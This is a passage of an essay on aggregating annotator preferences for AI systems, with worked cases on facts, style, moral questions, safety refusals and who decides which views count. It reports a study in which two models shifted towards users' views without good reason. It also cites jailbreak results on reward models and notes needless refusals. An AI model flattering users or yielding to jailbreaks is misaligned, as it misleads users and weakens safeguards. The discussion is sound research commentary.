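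A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose the one-line mention of the Pell Grant, because the group that benefits least from it still gets 2, compared with 1 for the full guide and 0 for no mention. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator isn't enough for such goals, but two are enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The main objection is that such a rule gives a veto to any group that dislikes everything except its favourite, however small the group and however bad its reasons.

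### A factual dispute

Suppose a quarter of annotators prefer a response that says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A system that matched the population would repeat this error to a quarter of the users who asked. Users need the correct answer here, so the developer should check what it is instead of counting votes, and optimise strongly towards it.

Some factual questions are still open, and treating the majority's view as settled would be misleading. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. For factual questions, evidence should carry much more weight than popularity. Otherwise, responses would include common misconceptions as reasonable answers. The researchers recognise this danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each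 answer has, although they note that this is difficult for language models.

### A style preference

If some users like short answers and others like long ones, the system should adapt to each user. This doesn't harm anyone else, and the user can correct a wrong guess in a few words. When the system knows nothing about the user, it can pick the more popular style.

The case for variety is stronger in creative work. Slocum and colleagues asked a conventionally trained model for many two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it kept giving the doctor the same name. Each story may be good, but millions of users would get nearly the same one. Their model trained with a separate weight for variety produced more varied stories, with less loss of quality than the usual method of making word choices more random. It also did better on hard maths problems when given 128 attempts, since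 repeating a failed approach doesn't help, but the conventional model did best on easier problems.

### A contested moral question

When a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a response that sets out the main positions and the reasons for them is more useful than an answer chosen at random in proportion to public opinion. Random choice would represent the population, but the user would see only one side and not know it was chosen at random.

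Adapting to the user is more tempting and riskier. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a system can reflect a whole population's range of views and still tell each user only what that user already believes. They want the system to point out where reasonable people disagree, and to change its position when given new reasons but not because the user is annoyed. In their small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to move towards the user's view without giving good grounds. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also worry about echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for each person.

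There is a reasonable case against surveying every position whenever values come up, because a system that does so will seem evasive. A vegetarian who asks for help with a speech against factory farming, for example, doesn't need a paragraph defending it. The user's goal should settle most cases. Someone who asks for an argument should get one, while someone trying to make up their mind should hear the strongest objections to their own view. If the system can't tell which the user wants, it can ask.

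Labels can help decide which positions belong in the answer, particularly if annotators mark which responses they find acceptable. Vote shares are much less useful for deciding how much space each position gets, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

### A safety refusal

Suppose 95% of people want an AI system to refuse a dangerous request and 5% want it to help. Having the system help 5% of the time would not be a compromise, because someone who wants the dangerous answer can keep asking until they get it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting the answer at least once. Adapting the system to each user also fails, since the people most eager for a permissive setting may be the ones who should not have it. Clarifying questions help honest users, but other users can lie in their answers.

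A written rule suits these cases better. For the video game about overthrowing the US government, a sensible rule might allow plots, characters and invented weapons but forbid instructions that would work in a real attack. Annotators then judge whether each response follows the rule, which is the kind of task alpha was designed for. A low alpha would now suggest that the rule is unclear or that annotators need more training.

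Where no rule exists yet, predicted disagreement can serve as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, scored the harmful response above a safe one in 25% of cases. They then trained a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and scored responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of that distribution. This reduced the figure to 13%, with accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons two percentage points lower than the standard model's. A model trained only on harmlessness labels reduced it to 4%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. It is therefore best to know which criterion applies to a prompt, and to use the pessimistic estimate only when the developer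 doesn't know. Applied to every prompt, the estimate would also penalise satire and unusual fiction.

Critics of rules, including Halpern, Micha and colleagues, note that a list of principles for an AI system is itself made by combining people's views, and that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. A rule can also be too strict, and users who get a needless refusal may never appear in the developer's data. These are good reasons to revise rules often, but they don't make a random choice between helping and refusing any safer.

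### Which preferences deserve weight, and who decides

Even a preference that stays the same in every repeat test may not deserve weight. It matters whom the preference affects. A user who wants blunt criticism of their own essay is asking for something that mostly affects themselves, whereas a user who wants the system to insult other people is asking for something that harms those people. It also matters whether the preference depends on a false belief, since someone who prefers a response only because they think a useless medicine works would presumably change their mind if they learned that it doesn't.

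Popularity is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues identify outlying reward functions by how often they disagree with the population. This method would catch some hateful views, but it would miss a prejudice that most people share, and it could remove a small religious community's harmless wishes about how others speak of its customs. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that developers will need further restrictions, such as for safety, and that some choices about where to draw the line will be subjective or arbitrary.

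Developers cannot avoid deciding which views count, because a majority vote, a Borda count and a drift penalty of 0.1 each favour some people over others. One could object that making this decision explicitly just imposes the developer's values. The objection has some merit, but an explicit decision at least gives critics something specific to dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own proposal, since somebody has to judge whether a change of position was principled.

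*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering. LaCroix asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The people a system affects, many of whom will never label a comparison or even use the system, need ways to contest the answer.

In practice the developer decides, within the law. It can publish the rule it chose, the population it consulted and the objections it overruled, and it can give outsiders a way to challenge the result. For the college assistant, choosing the full guide means judging that the grant matters more to a low-income student than a shorter answer does to a well-off one. That judgment seems right to me only because of the benefits given in the table. With real students, the developer would have to ask them how much they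 valued the information.
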